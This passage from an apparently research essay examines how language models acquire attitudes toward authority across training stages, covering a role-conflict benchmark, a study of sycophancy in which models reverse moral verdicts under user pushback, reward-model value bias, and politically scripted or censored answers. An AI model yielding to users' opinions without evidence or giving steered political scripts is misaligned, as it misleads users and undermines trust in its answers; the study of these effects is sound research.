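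In one dataset meant to teach harmlessness, the better answer in each pair was safer than the worse one, so the method predicted that training would make the model more cautious. The model instead became less cautious, because even the better answers were more harmful than what it would have written itself. Similarly, preference data that favours the less deferential answer in every pair could still make a model more deferential, if both answers are more deferential than what the model would have written before training.

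### Family, work and duty

*ROLECONFLICTBENCH* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared training stages by asking models which of two conflicting everyday roles should come first. Each of its 13,914 stories describes someone with two such roles, such as a delivery driver who is running late but is also a citizen who wants to watch an election forum. The stories vary in how urgent each duty is. A model that always chose the more urgent duty would score 0, and higher scores mean that urgency matters less to the model's choices.

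Post-training had no consistent effect. Olmo 2 32B fell from 85.6 as a base model to 79.3 in its final version, while Qwen3 30B rose from 75.2 to 82.8. Olmo 2's preference for family roles over those in the other four groups also fell, from 56.9% to 42.9%, so post-training changed which duties it ranked first.

These scores are hard to interpret. Shin and colleagues compare them with a random-choice baseline of 50, which assumes many answers per comparison. But for any pair of roles, only three stories make a given role the more urgent one. A model that chose at random once per story would score about 75, so scores near 75 may partly reflect inconsistency.

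The test also measures attitudes toward political authority only indirectly. Models name the value behind each choice, and the options include conformity and power, but the test defines these in terms of social expectations, status and control over others. A model could cite conformity more often without becoming any more willing to recommend obeying a government. A model that prefers work to family doesn't necessarily prefer the state either, since the occupations include scientists and lifeguards as well as police officers.

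### The same average on different questions

Huang and Cai's study of sycophancy covers 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, far more than any of these studies. Sycophancy is yielding to a user's opinion without new evidence, so the study measures deference to users, not to the state. Its results are relevant here because they show how misleading an average can be when researchers compare training stages.

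In each trial, the model reads a short account of something a person did, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same point. The user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The amount of yielding is

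$$S=P(\text{reversal}\mid\text{disagreement})-P(\text{reversal}\mid\text{neutral remark})$$

averaged over both first verdicts. The neutral remark is a necessary control, because models often reverse themselves without any pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B did so 46% of the time.

In most lineages, models already yielded before post-training. Between the base model and the final version, *S* typically rose or fell by 0.11, depending on the lineage. A researcher who looked only at these averages might conclude that models mostly inherit sycophancy from pretraining.

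The results for individual questions point the other way. Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier checkpoint predicts which questions the final model yields on. To exclude questions whose answers are simply unstable, they first made a prediction from the earlier checkpoint's behaviour without pressure, then added its behaviour under pressure:

$$I=1-\frac{\text{squared error with both}}{\text{squared error without pressure data}}$$

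*I* is 0 if the pressure data add nothing and 1 if they remove all the remaining error. The median *I* for base models across the lineages was 0.03. For the Instruct version of Olmo 3 7B, *I* was 0.53 after fine-tuning and 0.92 after preference optimization. Post-training therefore largely determined which questions the model yielded on, even where it barely changed the average.

Two models built on Llama 3.1 8B show how differently models with the same base can behave after different post-training. On the peanut story, disagreement raised the chance of a reversal from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant. The type of post-training also matters. When Olmo 3's developers skipped fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, that model predicted much more of the result, with *I* between 0.33 and 0.94.

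Attitudes to authority may not behave in the same way, because an attitude is closer to what a model answers without pressure, which Huang and Cai treat as a control and do not track across training stages. But similar overall rates could still hide differences in individual answers. If a base model and an assistant both favour obedience on 30% of questions, but on different questions, tracing the base model's answers to the corpus will not explain the assistant's. A study of authority should therefore compare checkpoints question by question.

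Their results also show that an attitude found in a base model need not come from ordinary web text. In Olmo 3 7B, *S* jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, the stage that introduces instruction data. That stage also introduced other material, so the instruction data may not be the cause. Apertus's pretraining mix also contains instruction-style text, but its *S* stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. Whatever caused the jump in Olmo, a researcher who wants to attribute an attitude to web documents should also measure it before midtraining begins.

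### Pretraining inside post-training

Post-training depends partly on pretraining, even when it changes a model's answers. One reason is that developers often decide what reinforcement learning should encourage by using a reward model, which is a pretrained language model further trained to score answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian and colleagues compared ten open reward models and found that their preferences depended on which model they were built from. Those built from Llama favoured words about agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built from Google's Gemma favoured words about care and belonging. The difference remained when the preference data and training procedure were identical.

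If the same is true of obedience, an assistant could learn deference during reinforcement learning because of documents in the reward model's pretraining corpus. Measuring checkpoints would correctly show that the change happened during reinforcement learning, but its source would be pretraining text, possibly from another company. Something similar could have happened with Olmo 3, because another developer's model, Qwen3 32B, scored its chat replies during reinforcement learning.

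Other language models write many of the example answers in post-training data, and an assistant trained to imitate those answers may pick up attitudes that the other models learned from their own pretraining corpora. A researcher who finds that an attitude first appears in fine-tuning should therefore find out who or what wrote the examples.

Pretraining data can also limit what post-training achieves. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, identical post-training reduced the differences caused by pretraining data, but they remained large.

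### Deliberate political steering

Developers may also train political positions into a model on purpose, sometimes because a government requires it. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, found that Chinese models declined questions about Chinese politics more often than models from elsewhere. Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, looked for forbidden subjects by writing the first words of a model's reply and letting the model continue. On some of these subjects, a DeepSeek model skipped its usual reasoning and gave answers in line with the Communist Party's positions. Einwiller and colleagues caution that political steering also occurs outside authoritarian countries.

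A refusal is not evidence of an attitude. In AuAu, DeepSeek V3.2 refused 62% of the closed items on one German questionnaire, but Qwen3 refused 89% and the largest Olmo model refused more than half. Several of the statements are antisemitic or praise National Socialism, so the models more likely refused because the content is offensive than to protect any government. A model can also refuse items that it is able to answer. On a short authoritarianism scale, DeepSeek's refusals fell from 54% to 6% when the system prompt called for authoritarian views.

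Scripted answers are harder to recognize because they look like opinions. Several signs would point to a script:

- The answer uses almost the same words however the question is phrased, and hardly varies when the researcher samples it repeatedly.
- It appears only when the question names a particular leader, event or country. A model that had absorbed a general attitude to protest from its corpus should also show it when asked about an invented country.
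- It is missing from the base model and appears abruptly after one stage of post-training.

The first two signs are not enough on their own. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models can reproduce official Chinese slogans, which are common on the web, so a model may produce fixed phrases that no one deliberately trained it to use. The best check is to give the base model a neutral opening about China's political system. If it completes the text with the same slogan, the slogan came from pretraining. If its completions express a range of views but the assistant always gives one, later training narrowed the range.

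Even that comparison does not establish intent. A developer can steer a model during pretraining by filtering the corpus, as Tilde did with Russian propaganda, and post-training can change a political answer by accident. Better evidence of a deliberate choice would be a document such as a list of forbidden topics or a set of prescribed answers. Researchers should also run the downloaded model themselves where they can, because a company's website may add a system prompt or delete the model's replies.

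### A rule for assigning a stance to a stage

A researcher can ask a model the same questions at each checkpoint and attribute a stance to the earliest stage after which it appears at every checkpoint. Suppose a model chooses obedience 62% of the time before midtraining, 60% as a base model, 75% after fine-tuning and 73% at the end of training. The researcher would attribute the leaning to pretraining and the increase to fine-tuning. If the first two figures were 35% and 33%, the researcher would attribute the whole leaning to fine-tuning. If the leaning appeared early, disappeared and then returned, the researcher would attribute it to the stage in which it returned.

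Differences between checkpoints have to be larger than those caused by rewording the questions and, ideally, by repeating the training with another seed. The checkpoints also have to be equally able to answer. Giving each the same brief fine-tuning on politically neutral questions before the test can help, much as Waight and colleagues gave every version of Llama 2 the same instructions. A leaning that appears after such training probably came from the earlier stages, since the added examples contained nothing about politics.

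The rule identifies when a stance first appears but does not fully explain it. A stance found in both the base model and the assistant may have survived post-training, or the model may have learned it again during post-training. A stance that first appears in fine-tuning may still depend on associations that the model learned from its pretraining corpus, as the experiment with Trump's writing style suggested.

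When stages interact, no rule of this kind can divide the credit. These invented figures show how often a model chooses obedience, depending on whether its corpus contained sermons on the subject:

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus without the sermons | 40% | 42% |
| Full corpus | 60% | 70% |

The sermons alone add 20 points and post-training alone adds 2, but together they add 30. The remaining 8 points appear only when both are present. Someone who measured only the full-corpus model, before and after post-training, would see an increase from 60% to 70% and credit all 10 points to post-training. Discovering the interaction requires a second model, pretrained without the sermons and given the same post-training. Even with all four figures, assigning the 8 points to either stage would be arbitrary.
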